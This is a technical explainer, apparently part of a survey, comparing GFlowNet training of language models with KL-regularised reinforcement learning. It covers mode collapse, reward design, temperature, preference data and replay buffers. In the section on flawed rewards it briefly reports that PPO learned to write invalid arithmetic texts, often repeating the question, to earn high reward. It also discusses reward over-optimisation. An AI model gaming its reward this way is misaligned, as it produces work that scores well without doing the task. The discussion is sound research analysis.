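Subtrajectory balance has a counterpart in reinforcement learning too. Path consistency learning, which Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a policy together with a soft value V(s) for each partial text s. The soft value is the highest total of score and entropy bonus that any policy can still achieve from s. For a segment from sᵢ to sⱼ, with a score only at the end of the text, the method squares

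V(sᵢ) − V(sⱼ) + β·log π(yᵢ₊₁ … yⱼ | sᵢ)

Substituting V(s) = β·log F(s) turns this into β times the SubTB residual. The two losses therefore differ only by a factor of β², as *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) proves. The flow of 9 at the token "a" corresponds to a soft value of β·log 9. The soft value of the empty text is β·log Z, which is the highest possible value of J when log R includes the reference model.

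Researchers used path consistency for text before Hu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with GFlowNet losses. In *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (2021), Guo, Tan and colleagues treated a language model's logits as estimates of future reward and computed V(s) from them, using a slowly updated copy of the model. One of their losses covers a single token, and another covers everything from a given prefix to the end of the text. When the prefix is empty, the second loss is trajectory balance with V in place of log Z. They trained on existing datasets as well as the model's own samples. They applied the method to learning from noisy examples, attacking text classifiers and writing prompts for other language models, and report better results than earlier reinforcement learning methods on all three tasks. Their objective included an entropy bonus but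 no reference model, so any incentive to write fluent text had to come from the reward.

For molecules, the equivalence needs a correction, because entropy-regularised reinforcement learning otherwise counts a molecule's reward once for each construction order. In the earlier example, one molecule has a reward of 6 out of a total of 10. If it had two orders and all the others had one, it would appear 12/16, or 75%, of the time instead of 60%. Bengio and colleagues had established the equivalence for trees, and later work claimed that it held only for trees. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) refuted this claim by adding the logarithm of the backward probability to the score at each step. In the example, this subtracts log 2 from the score of each of the two orders and restores the 60%. Deleu and colleagues extended the correction to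 rewards that arrive partway through construction. The correction is zero for left-to-right text, because each text has only one construction order.

Experiments by Deleu and colleagues are consistent with the algebra. They trained models to generate evolutionary trees for six biological datasets and measured the correlation between each tree's log-probability and its score. The correlations for trajectory balance and path consistency differed by at most 0.04 on every dataset. Soft actor-critic has the same optimum but was often worse, so methods that share an optimum can differ considerably after a finite amount of training. On one dataset, its correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.78 for trajectory balance and 0.74 for path consistency.

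### Texts from other sources

The gradient equivalence holds only when the training texts are sampled from the current policy. To estimate the gradient of the KL divergence from older texts, an algorithm has to weight each text by π(y)/q(y), where π is the current policy and q is the distribution that produced the text. Each weight is a product of per-token ratios, so small differences compound. If π gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than q did, the weight of that text is about 21,000, and a few such texts can dominate an update. PPO clips the ratio for each token, which limits the noise but biases the gradient. Trajectory balance needs no weights because its loss is zero for every text when the policy matches the target distribution.

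Whitammer and colleagues measured the effect on a problem small enough to solve exactly. They trained samplers to draw from the about 29,000 possible causal graphs over five variables, then computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each sampler's distribution and the correct one. This divergence is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69.

| Training method | Source of training samples | Divergence from target |
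|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | exploratory policy | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance | current policy | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL | current policy | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL with weights | exploratory policy | 0.656 |

Trajectory balance did about as badly as direct minimisation of the reverse KL divergence when both used samples from the current policy. Samples from an exploratory policy improved trajectory balance by a factor of about 500 but made the weighted KL method worse. This supports combining trajectory balance with exploration, and suggests that the loss alone does not prevent a narrow result. The size of the gap may not carry over to language models, which start from a pretrained policy and work in a much larger space. The advantage is also not unique to GFlowNets, because path consistency learning, a reinforcement learning method, can use exploratory samples without weights too.

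### Does reinforcement learning collapse where GFlowNets do not?

Without a KL or entropy term, the best policy in reinforcement learning always writes the text with the highest score. The common claim that reinforcement learning collapses onto a few answers, while GFlowNets do not, is therefore largely right about reinforcement learning in this case.

Collapse can happen even when many texts tie for the highest score. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Its simplified model gives each kind of answer its own logit and includes no KL penalty. If one correct solution has a probability of 30% and another 10%, the first appears three times as often in training, so its logit rises three times as fast and the gap between them widens. The probability of the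 correct solution that starts out most likely approaches 100%, although any mixture of correct solutions would earn the same reward.

Adding a KL penalty gives the objective a single optimum, and if the reference model gives every text some probability, so does the optimum. On these grounds, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. But a positive probability can be far too small to matter. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that at common settings the optimum itself is collapsed. Dividing the target probabilities of two texts cancels Z:

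π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If two texts are equally likely under the reference model and have scores of 1.00 and 0.99, the first is 1.3 times as likely as the second under the target distribution when β = 0.04. When β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of weak regularisation, it is about 22,000 times as likely.

If the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1, so the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between the two texts whatever the value of β. If the reference model writes one correct proof 1,000 times less often than another, that proof is still 1,000 times rarer at the optimum. This explains why training would not even out correct solutions, but not why they would become less varied than under the reference model. Any such narrowing has to come from the training process or from the model's inability to represent the target.

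The argument also applies to GFlowNets, because GX-Chen and colleagues derive it from the target distribution, regardless of the training algorithm. A GFlowNet trained on π_ref·exp(r/β) with β = 0.001 has the same narrow target, and would reproduce it exactly if training were perfect. It would write more varied text only if its developer chose a larger β or a different reward.

Reinforcement learning can make the same change. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which raises the scores of good texts that the reference model rarely writes until all good texts have the same target probability. The rarer of the two proofs needs a bonus of β·log 1,000, which is only 0.007 when β is 0.001. They report that MARA made the outputs of language models and a molecule-design model more varied without lowering quality.

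A larger β can also lower accuracy. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which studies mathematical reasoning, raised GRPO's KL coefficient to 0.04. This delayed collapse during training but gave substantially lower accuracy, because the policy stayed too close to the reference model. Developers who care mainly about accuracy therefore have a reason to weaken or drop the penalty. Comparing the resulting model with a GFlowNet whose reward includes the reference model cannot show which algorithm preserves variety better, because the two have different targets. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the KL penalty only counteracts the pressure toward collapse that comes from maximizing the average score, and that it needs careful tuning. Its alternative divides each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, which leads to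 sampling in proportion to reward without a KL term.

A weak penalty also matters more when the model cannot represent the target exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a score of 1 for valid texts and 0 for others. Suppose training can reach only two policies. A varied one is valid 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the reference, while a narrow one is valid 99% of the time and has a divergence of 5. Their values of J are 0.95 − β and 0.99 − 5β, so the narrow policy has the higher J whenever β is below 0.01. It is then also closer to the target in reverse KL divergence, so on-policy trajectory balance favors it too. A loss computed on off-policy texts may lead to a different trade-off, depending on which texts it covers.

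*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) raises the same concern about FlowRL, a recent GFlowNet-style method for training reasoning models. It argues that FlowRL remains prone to concentrating on a few solutions because it still minimises the reverse KL divergence. The drinks example has the same coverage problem. A policy that almost never writes water can learn a Z of 9, and its own samples then give almost no sign that water is missing.

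Wang and colleagues directly observed collapse in GFlowNet-trained language models. The models' early tokens became much less varied, so different outputs began almost identically, and some models wrote texts that were systematically too long or too short. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to weak feedback on early tokens and to replay buffers that kept returning a narrow set of high-reward texts. Together with the poor on-policy results for causal graphs, this shows that the second half of the popular claim does not hold in general.

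### What the update leaves out

Trajectory balance training does not follow the full gradient of its own average loss. The policy determines which texts appear in training, so it can lower the average loss in two ways: by correcting the probabilities of the texts it samples, or by sampling texts whose errors are already small. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, write the full gradient as

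∇E_π[L_TB] = E_π[∇L_TB] + E_π[L_TB·∇log π]

Standard training keeps only the first term, which corrects errors. The equivalence with the KL divergence also applies only to this term. The second term would steer the policy away from texts with large errors. Under the uniform policy, the squared residuals for coffee, tea and water are 0.35, 0.01 and 1.45. Minimising the second term would raise the probability of tea the most, because its error is smallest, even though coffee is the drink the policy writes too rarely.

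Reversing the sign of this term for every text would help the policy explore texts with large errors, but it would raise the probability of water the most, and the policy already writes water too often. Dall'Antonia and colleagues therefore reverse it only for texts with negative residuals, which the policy writes too rarely. In this example, coffee is the only such text. They call the method Negative Reinforce Dynamics (NRD) and prove that it keeps the same solution as trajectory balance in a simplified setting where each text has its own logit. The correction shrinks with the square of the residual, so it acts mainly when the policy is far from the target.

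On a grid whose target consists of two rings, NRD ended with a total variation distance of 0.11 from the target, compared with 0.64 for standard trajectory balance. (This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and ranges from 0 to 1.) In a search for antimicrobial peptides, NRD found an average of 11,637 distinct sequences that a classifier rated as promising, compared with 111 for trajectory balance. Dall'Antonia and colleagues used small networks and four training runs per method, and they did not test language models. Still, the results show that ordinary trajectory balance can end up far from the target even though the target is its only exact solution.

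### Minimising the forward divergence

Other methods approximate the same target by minimising the forward KL divergence, KL(π*‖π). Its gradient is −E_π*[∇log π(y)], so minimising it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on samples from the target. Those samples aren't available, so the methods draw texts from another distribution q and weight them by π*(y)/q(y). According to Xun and colleagues, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC) fine-tunes a model on weighted samples from an earlier version of itself, and f-DPG generalises the approach from KL to other f-divergences.

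When a uniform policy trains on its own samples, GDC-style training gives coffee, tea and water weights of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Sampling any of the three raises its probability, most strongly for coffee, whereas under trajectory balance sampling tea or water lowers its probability. Subtracting 1 from every weight leaves the average gradient unchanged and gives the forward KL loss from the family that Fawkes and Hartford derived. GDC-style training and that GFlowNet loss therefore have the same average gradient when the samples come from the policy itself and Z is correct.

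Training with the forward KL divergence ignores any text with a reward of zero, because its weight is zero. Trajectory balance uses the logarithm of the reward, which is undefined at zero, so developers have to give unacceptable texts a small positive reward. Ignoring these texts is simpler, but if only one sample in 100,000 is acceptable, almost all the samples contribute nothing to training.

Estimating the forward KL divergence also requires the kind of noisy weights that trajectory balance avoids off policy. Whitammer and colleagues found that, on a grid with four high-reward regions, forward KL training found all four sooner than other methods but reproduced their probabilities less accurately than trajectory balance. On molecules, no setting of off-policy forward KL training reached a correlation above 0.1 between log-probability and log-reward. For text, Xun and colleagues found that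 none of GFlowNet fine-tuning, GDC and f-DPG clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning on exact samples from the target distribution.

Replacing the penalty in J with the forward divergence KL(π_ref‖π) changes the optimum from π* to a distribution proportional to π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)), as setting the derivative of the new objective to zero shows. The constant c is larger than the highest score and makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this distribution can also concentrate on a single group of high-scoring texts when β is small.

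## What reward should the model match, and what if it is wrong?

GFlowNet training and KL-penalised reinforcement learning can have the same target distribution, so what the trained model writes depends largely on the reward its developer chooses. The usual reward is π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), where the reference model's probability, π_ref(y), keeps the text fluent and the exponentiated score, exp(r(y)/β), favours texts that do the task well.

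Wang and colleagues trained models to write molecules as strings of text. They scored each molecule with a drug-likeness rating between 0 and 1 and set 1/β to 50, so a molecule rated 0.1 higher gets e⁵ (about 148) times the weight. In red-teaming, the score often comes from a toxicity classifier.

The score can also be a log-probability. For the story about the hungry cat, the reward is the usual one with β = 1 and the log-probability of the ending as the score. To continue a text with a likely sentence, Hu and colleagues drop the score and set the reward to the reference model's probability raised to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature below 1.

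### What the reference model prevents

If a developer drops the reference model and uses exp(r/β) alone, with scores that are never negative, every possible text adds at least 1 to Z. There are infinitely many texts, so Z is infinite and no target distribution exists. With the reference model, Z is the average of exp(r/β) over texts sampled from that model, so it can't exceed exp(r/β) at the highest score.

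A length limit also keeps Z finite, but it doesn't make the target sensible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, texts of the maximum length outnumber all shorter ones by about 50,000 to 1, so they get nearly all the probability unless the score strongly favours short texts.

Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the reference term from trajectory balance training. The share of valid molecules fell from 99.8% to 38.1%, and the valid ones averaged 10 tokens, the length limit. But the molecules also became much less varied, which would not be expected from a flatter target, so training probably also failed to match the target.

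### How small should a zero reward be?

The floor, a small positive reward that replaces a zero, affects both the target and the training. Suppose the reference model writes an acceptable text once in 1,000 attempts, and the second factor of the reward is 1 for acceptable texts and a floor ε for the rest. With ε = 0.01, only 9% of the target's texts are acceptable, because unacceptable texts are much more common. Lowering ε to 10⁻⁵ raises the acceptable share to 99%.

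Lowering the floor further has little benefit and makes training harder. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, the squared residual of an unacceptable text is about 21 with a floor of 10⁻⁵ and 260 with a floor of 10⁻¹⁰. Most of the loss then comes from texts that the model only needs to avoid. An exponentiated score of 0 or 1 already has a floor, since a failure gets e^(−1/β) times the weight of a success. A β of 0.087 corresponds to a floor of 10⁻⁵.

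### Many poor texts against one good one

The same problem can arise even when no reward is zero, as it did when a thousand poor completions crowded out the three drinks. If one text has a reward of 100 and 10,000 others have a reward of 0.1 each, a perfect sampler produces the good text only 9% of the time. Squaring the rewards raises this to 99%.

Raising the reward to the power 1/T makes this adjustment gradual. The table shows the example at several temperatures, including those Hu and colleagues moved between during training.

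| Temperature T | Power 1/T | Share of the good text | Use by Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 5% | start of training, stories and arithmetic |
| 1 | 1 | 9% | |
| 0.85 | 1.18 | 25% | end of annealing, stories |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 50% | |
| 0.5 | 2 | 99% | end of annealing, arithmetic |

Hu and colleagues annealed the temperature, lowering it in equal steps over the first 100 to 150 updates. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between log-rewards, so the early residuals are smaller and the target stays broad while the model explores. Only the final temperature determines the distribution the model should end up with.

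Temperatures above 1 need a length limit even when the reward is a language model's own probability. For example, a model might choose evenly among 20 tokens and stop with a probability of 5% at each step. At T = 1.1, the total reward of all texts of a given length then grows by about 25% with each extra token, so Z is infinite without a limit. Hu and colleagues capped the story sentences at 25 tokens and the arithmetic chains at 20.

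Lowering T differs from lowering β because it also sharpens the reference model. If each token has a probability of 0.2, a given 5-token sentence is 3,125 times as likely under the reference model as a given 10-token one. Setting T to 0.5 raises this ratio to 9.8 million, whereas halving β leaves it unchanged. Low values of T therefore favour short texts, which is a good reason for the 5-token minimum that Hu and colleagues set in both tasks. One of their sampled sentence continuations, from a run with T = 0.875 and no score, was just "Please share."

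Length normalisation can change the target as well. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, which applies trajectory balance to large reasoning models, divide log(π/π_ref) by the number of tokens. The residual is then zero when

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + |y|·(r(y)/β − c)

where |y| is the length and c takes the place of log Z. If r/β exceeds c by 0.01, a 100-token answer gets 2.7 times its reference probability, but a 1,000-token answer with the same score gets 22,000 times. Liu and colleagues call the approximation mild because answers to reasoning problems tend to have similar lengths. Where lengths vary widely, the target favours long answers among the high-scoring ones.

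### Does matching the whole distribution protect against a wrong reward?

Hu and colleagues argue that GFlowNet fine-tuning is robust to a flawed reward because it doesn't collapse onto a single peak of the reward. In their arithmetic task, PPO learned to write texts that earned high rewards but were not valid calculations, often just repeating the question.

They cite *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) for this. Its theorem shows that the objective of reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus equals the worst average score a policy can get when an adversary replaces the score with another from a set containing only scores that are not much lower than the original. Eysenbach and Levine add that a policy is robust only if the entropy bonus is fairly large. An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019),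 also limits the result to "a certain class of reward functions".

The same reasoning works with a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus. If r is the score used in training and r̃ is the true score, then for any policy

E_π[r̃] ≥ J(π) − β·log E_ref[exp((r − r̃)/β)]

where J is the penalised objective from the previous section and E_ref is the average over the reference model's texts. The last term is the cost of the errors in the score. It is small when the score overrates only texts that the reference model almost never writes, and large when it overrates common ones.

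Over-optimisation involves reward errors on text that the reference model rarely writes. Suppose the reference model writes a piece of nonsense once in a billion texts, and the reward model scores it 5 when it deserves 0, like everything else. A model that only maximised reward would always write it. At β = 1, the target distribution contains it about once in 7 million texts, but at β = 0.2, it makes up 98.6% of the target. The reference model and a large enough β together keep such nonsense rare, so KL-penalised reinforcement learning offers the same protection.

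Changing β does not make a common error rarer if the error doesn't affect the score. If half of the reference model's solutions contain such an error, half of the target's solutions do too, and so will half of the samples from a model that matches the target perfectly. Taking a majority vote over several samples can help if the correct solutions agree on one answer and the faulty ones give many different answers, but not if the faulty solutions also agree.

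Hu and colleagues found errors of this kind in their own model. Given 7 + 3 + 4 − 9 + 9, the model left out one of the nines and answered 5 instead of 14. Other mistakes came from copying the wrong number or operator. The researchers suggest that the reward model rates chains with these errors as highly as correct ones, so the GFlowNet learns to write them, and that a better reward model could reduce the errors.

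The paper's examples of PPO's output are harder to reconcile with the robustness claim. For 1 − 9 + 8, PPO's invalid text had a log-reward of −13.17, and the GFlowNet's correct chain had −27.75. A model that sampled exactly in proportion to reward would write the invalid text about 2.1 million times as often as the correct chain. In the other two examples, the ratios are about 11,000 and 870 (though the minimum length may have ruled out the shortest invalid text). Lower temperatures would increase all three ratios.

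So the GFlowNet gave correct answers here by not matching its reward, most likely because of its training data. Hu and colleagues started the replay buffer with correct worked examples, and accuracy dropped sharply without them. This is a useful result about guiding a model with good examples, but weak evidence that matching a distribution makes a faulty reward safe.

The more direct remedy is to change the reward. *GFlowPO* trains a language model to write prompts for another model. Its initial reward was the reference probability of a prompt multiplied by the likelihood of the correct training answers given that prompt. On most tasks, this likelihood correlated only weakly with test accuracy, so GFlowPO replaced it with accuracy on the training examples.

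### GDPO and human preferences

Human preferences are harder to match because no program can check whether a reply is helpful. A dataset usually contains pairs of replies to the same prompt, labelled with the one people preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs without a separate reward model, by raising π/π_ref for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Its derivation starts from the same target, π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, so in theory DPO does not purely maximise reward either. In practice, it can overfit, because the loss on a pair with a fixed label always falls as the gap between the two ratios grows.

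Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024), in *GDPO*, replaced the DPO loss with a GFlowNet loss on the same kind of data. It is the subtrajectory loss of Hu and colleagues restricted to one-token segments, which makes it a detailed balance loss. Training adds up the losses for the preferred and the rejected reply. If s_k is the text up to token k, the log-reward at that point has three terms:

- (1/α)·log of an indicator that is 1 for a finished, preferred reply and 0 otherwise
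- log π_ref(y_k | s_{k−1}), the reference log-probability of the latest token
- π_ref(⊤ | s_k)^(1/γ), which favours stopping where the reference model would stop

The settings α and γ lie between 0 and 1. Without the third term, replies may end abruptly.

Two features of this reward make the results hard to interpret. The indicator's logarithm is 0 for a finished, preferred reply and minus infinity otherwise, and dividing by α changes neither value. An implementation must replace minus infinity with a finite number, which determines how much the preference counts. The second term covers only the latest token, whereas the usual reward uses the probability of the whole text. If the code follows the formula literally, the target is much flatter than DPO's, and this alone could make the output more varied. The training data is another limit, because two replies per prompt give little information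 about the rest of the distribution.

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on dialogue and summarisation. GPT-4 judged how often each model's reply was better than the dataset's own. They measured diversity as the average distance between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The dialogue results below also include DPO at higher sampling temperatures, which make token choice more random.

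| Method | Sampling temperature | Win rate (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 1.0 | 43.7 ± 9.0 | 69.0 |
| DPO | 1.0 | 51.8 ± 1.9 | 35.3 |
| DPO | 1.2 | 46.7 ± 1.8 | 42.8 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 20.6 ± 13.2 | 50.8 |

GDPO's replies were almost twice as diverse as DPO's, and raising DPO's sampling temperature did not make its replies as diverse before their quality collapsed. The difference in win rate, 8.1 points, is smaller than its standard error of about 9.2, so we can't tell from this comparison whether GDPO is worse or about as good. On summarisation, GDPO did worse than several baselines, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to the task requiring consistency.

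DPO is also easy to beat on diversity. Plain supervised fine-tuning scored 54.6 at a sampling temperature of 1.0, 14.4 points behind GDPO. At 0.8, it scored 47.2 and GDPO scored 50.0, so the gap shrank to 2.8 points. Embedding distance doesn't measure quality either, as the last row of the table shows.

GDPO is best read as an early result on small models. Kwon and colleagues did not test a learned reward model or training on the policy's own samples, and they warn that sampling in proportion to the reward can still produce biased output. Liu and colleagues have since trained models with up to 235 billion parameters, but they scored mathematics and code by checking answers and running tests. Those results don't establish how well the method works with a learned and possibly faulty model of human preferences.

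## Where do the training sequences come from?

The reward defines the target distribution, but the training texts determine how much of it the model learns. In the arithmetic task of Hu and colleagues, training used 1,000 updates of 512 solutions each, or roughly 500 solutions for each of about 1,000 problems. If the model writes a correct solution once in 10,000 attempts, its own samples would include a correct one for only about 5% of the problems. For the rest, the loss could only adjust the probabilities of wrong solutions relative to one another, and the model would have to generalise from the few problems it had solved.

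The frequency of each text also matters, because a real network usually can't bring every residual to zero at once and tends to fit best the texts it is trained on most often.

### The training loop

Hu and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the training set, such as an arithmetic problem with a known answer.
2. Collect texts from the current policy, from the same policy at a higher or lower sampling temperature (between 0.5 and 2), and from a replay buffer.
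3. Use a frozen model to compute the reward of each text and of each of its prefixes.
4. Compute the subtrajectory balance loss and update the policy.
5. Add the new texts to the buffer, discarding those with the lowest rewards when it is full.

The buffer has room for 25 texts in the story task and 50 in the arithmetic task.

Changing the sampling temperature changes which texts the model trains on, but not the target distribution. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens at each step, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. At a sampling temperature of 2, these become 91% and 9%. A 20-token text that contains the unlikely token three times is then sampled about 180 times as often. But a 200-token text that contains it three times is sampled about 28,000 times less often, because the sampler must also pick the likely token 197 times, each time at 91% instead of 99%. High temperatures therefore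 suit the short texts in these experiments much better than they would suit long mathematical reasoning.

### How much do the worked examples contribute?

In the arithmetic task, the model adds and subtracts several numbers using a calculator that handles only two at a time, so the model has to write out the intermediate steps. Hu and colleagues put 50 worked solutions into the replay buffer before training. They also trained on 1,000 problems with answers but no solutions. The table shows accuracy in percent. The training problems had three or four numbers, so the five-number problems test whether the model generalises.

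| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no examples | 10.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Prompting, 20 examples | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| GFlowNet, empty buffer | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| GFlowNet, 10 examples in buffer | 58.6 | 52.3 | 20.2 |
| GFlowNet, 25 examples in buffer | 48.8 | 56.8 | 24.6 |
| GFlowNet, 50 examples in buffer | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

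Without worked examples in the buffer, the GFlowNet did worse than PPO on all three kinds of problem, so its advantage over PPO depends on those examples. On problems with four or five numbers, it was about as accurate as the untrained model. Even this run used worked examples indirectly, because the reward model was given three before scoring each solution.

The examples alone do not explain the result. Supervised fine-tuning also learned from worked solutions, but it reached only 19.6% on four-number problems, compared with 52.3% for the GFlowNet with just 10 examples. GFlowNet training also uses problems that come without worked solutions, and a few good examples seem to give the search a starting point for finding solutions to other problems.

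The comparison can't show how much of the gain over PPO comes from the GFlowNet loss, because it doesn't include a model fine-tuned on the 50 solutions and then trained with PPO. The safest conclusion is that the GFlowNet made good use of examples that PPO never received. The ablation is also noisy. Going from 10 to 25 examples lowered accuracy on three-number problems by about 10 points, and going from 25 to 50 raised it by 46.

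A buffer that keeps the texts with the highest rewards may also lose its good examples. For 1 − 9 + 8, the reward model gave PPO's invalid text a much higher reward than a correct solution. If the policy generated that text, a full buffer would discard the correct solution before the invalid text.

In the second ablation, the model classified sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective after writing a reason of at most five tokens. Hu and colleagues prompted the model to write possible reasons for known labels and put these into the buffer. Accuracy is again in percent.

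| Method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet, reasons in buffer | 71.4 ± 1.8 | 81.1 ± 0.4 | 87.7 ± 2.2 |
| GFlowNet, empty buffer | 64.7 ± 8.9 | 68.7 ± 1.7 | 77.0 ± 5.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 ± 2.8 | 69.1 ± 0.8 | 89.7 ± 0.4 |

With 10 labels, the drop from 71.4% to 64.7% is smaller than the variation between the runs that lacked the reasons. The 12.4-point drop with 20 labels is much clearer. Without the reasons, the GFlowNet was about level with supervised fine-tuning at 10 and 20 labels and well behind it at 50. Starting the buffer with good examples mattered here too, but people didn't have to write any solutions. A model given the answer can often produce reasoning that leads to it more easily than it can find both the reasoning and the answer.

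### Which texts should the buffer keep and replay?

A replay rule determines which texts stay in the buffer and which of them return for training. Rules can combine these choices in different ways. *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers*, for example, keeps the newest samples but replays the best of them more often. *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024) concerns models that produce samples by gradually removing noise. Its buffer holds up to 600,000 samples and drops the oldest when it is full. The chance of replaying a sample is proportional to

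1 / (k·N + rank)

where N is the number of samples in the buffer and the best sample has the lowest rank. With 1,000 samples and k = 0.01, the best is about 92 times as likely to return as the worst. With k = 1, it is only twice as likely. The ranked rule worked slightly better than drawing uniformly.

Trajectory balance can in principle train on old texts, but these may show mistakes that the policy no longer makes and leave its new ones uncorrected. Recency matters most when separate machines generate the texts while the policy keeps changing.

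*An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of Using a Replay Buffer* (Vemgal, Lau and Precup, 2023) compared training without replay, with uniform replay, and with replay of the highest-reward objects. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 high-reward regions, replaying the highest-reward objects was the fastest way to find all the regions and to approach the target distribution. Each batch combined 16 new samples with 16 replayed ones. Using 32 new samples instead made the search worse, so the benefit did not come from larger batches.

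In experiments on molecules, training with uniform replay found almost exactly as many high-reward candidates as training without replay, while ranked replay found many more. The benefit therefore came from training on good samples more often, not merely from reusing old ones.

Wang and colleagues got a very different result when they fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to write arithmetic expressions that equal 24. Their setting has about 6,400 correct expressions, so they could list them all. The table compares replay rules under the same trajectory balance loss. The two-tier rule draws part of each batch from the highest-reward texts and the rest from the others.

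| Replay rule | Distinct correct expressions written | Share of output that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 5 | 100% |
| Two-tier | 104 | 99.9% |
| Drawn from the full list of correct expressions | 5,198 | 91.9% |

With ranked replay, the model was always right but wrote only about five different answers. A rule that also selects for variety gave results between those in the last two rows. No developer would have the full list in a real task, but the last row shows that this model and this loss could learn thousands of answers when the training texts covered them. Good coverage is not enough for every loss. With the same full list, subtrajectory balance produced correct expressions only 0.6% of the time, because the model almost never ended its texts.

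Ranked replay can narrow the output by hiding an error in Z, as with the earlier policy that almost never wrote water. Suppose 1,000 solutions each have a reward of 1 and all other texts have almost none, so the true Z is about 1,000. If the buffer holds 50 of these solutions, and the policy writes only those 50 and has learned a Z of 50, the loss on all 50 can be zero. The other 950 appear in neither the buffer nor the policy's own samples, so training doesn't reveal the error. Estimating Z from the same 50 texts would also give 50.

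The reference model can make this worse. All correct expressions have the same score, so ranking them by total reward depends on their probability under the reference model. The buffer then fills with expressions that model was already likely to write.

Vemgal and colleagues probably saw the opposite effect because their task was easier to cover. A modest buffer can hold examples from all 16 regions of a grid, but not thousands of separate solutions. In their molecule experiment, they also counted good candidates found during training, which does not show whether the final model still produces all of them. Ranked replay is useful when good texts are hard to find, but repeating the best ones can do more harm than good once the model finds them easily.

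### Sampling where the model is still wrong

Replay can return only texts that have already been found. Other methods look for new ones, for example by modifying high-reward texts, as the local search in Flow of Reasoning does. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) trains a second GFlowNet, the explorer, to sample high-reward objects that the main one samples too rarely. This method, Adaptive Complementary Exploration, trains the explorer with a loss called divergent trajectory balance.

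The method treats a text as covered if Z·π(y) is at least a·R(y), where Z and π belong to the main model and a is a threshold. The explorer has its own policy π_E and its own constant Z_E. For left-to-right text, its loss would be

(log[Z_E·π_E(y)/R(y)ᵇ])² if y is not covered

(log[1 + Z_E·π_E(y)/R(y)ᵇ])² if y is covered

Raising the rewards to the power b can flatten them, which makes exploration easier. The explorer's loss is ordinary trajectory balance on texts that are not covered. On covered texts, it approaches zero only as Z_E·π_E(y) approaches zero, which steers the explorer away from them.

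In the drinks example, suppose the main policy writes coffee 66% of the time, tea 33% and water 1%, and has learned a Z of 9. Coffee and tea then each have 99% of the flow they should have, but water has only 9%. With a = 0.2, water is the only drink not covered, so a perfectly trained explorer with b = 1 always writes water and has a Z_E of 1.

The main policy trains on both sets of samples. Its own samples get a weight of Z/(Z + Z_E), which is 90% here, and the explorer's get 10%. Water's share of the training weight rises from 1% to about 11%, and its large negative residual makes the main policy write it more often. Water counts as covered once it has a fifth of its proper flow, or about 2% of the output. Training on the main policy's own samples then has to raise it to 10%.

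Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that the main model samples from the correct target when both models have minimised their losses. At that point, if a is at most 1, Z_E is zero and the explorer no longer affects training. They also show that if both models have collapsed onto the same few objects, the explorer's average update pushes it towards the other objects. Earlier methods trained explorers to seek large losses or unfamiliar states, which could lead them back to regions that the main model already fitted well.

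The tests covered random walks, grids, strings of up to 64 bits, two selection problems and peptides, but no language models. The method matched the target best on the random walks and the grid. In a search among about 10¹³ short peptides, it found roughly ten times as many distinct sequences as the other methods did, counting only those that a classifier rated at least 95% likely to kill microbes.

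It is an open question whether this would work for language models. The developer would have to train a second policy, and the coverage test needs a good estimate of Z for every prompt. If the estimate is too high, the method will treat neglected texts as covered. The drinks example avoids this problem only because Z is already close to 10.

### Replay with a memory in the prompt

*GFlowPO* trains one model to write prompts for another and tests its exploration method on language models with 2 to 11 billion parameters. Scoring a prompt means running the second model on all the training questions, so reusing old scores saves a lot of computation.

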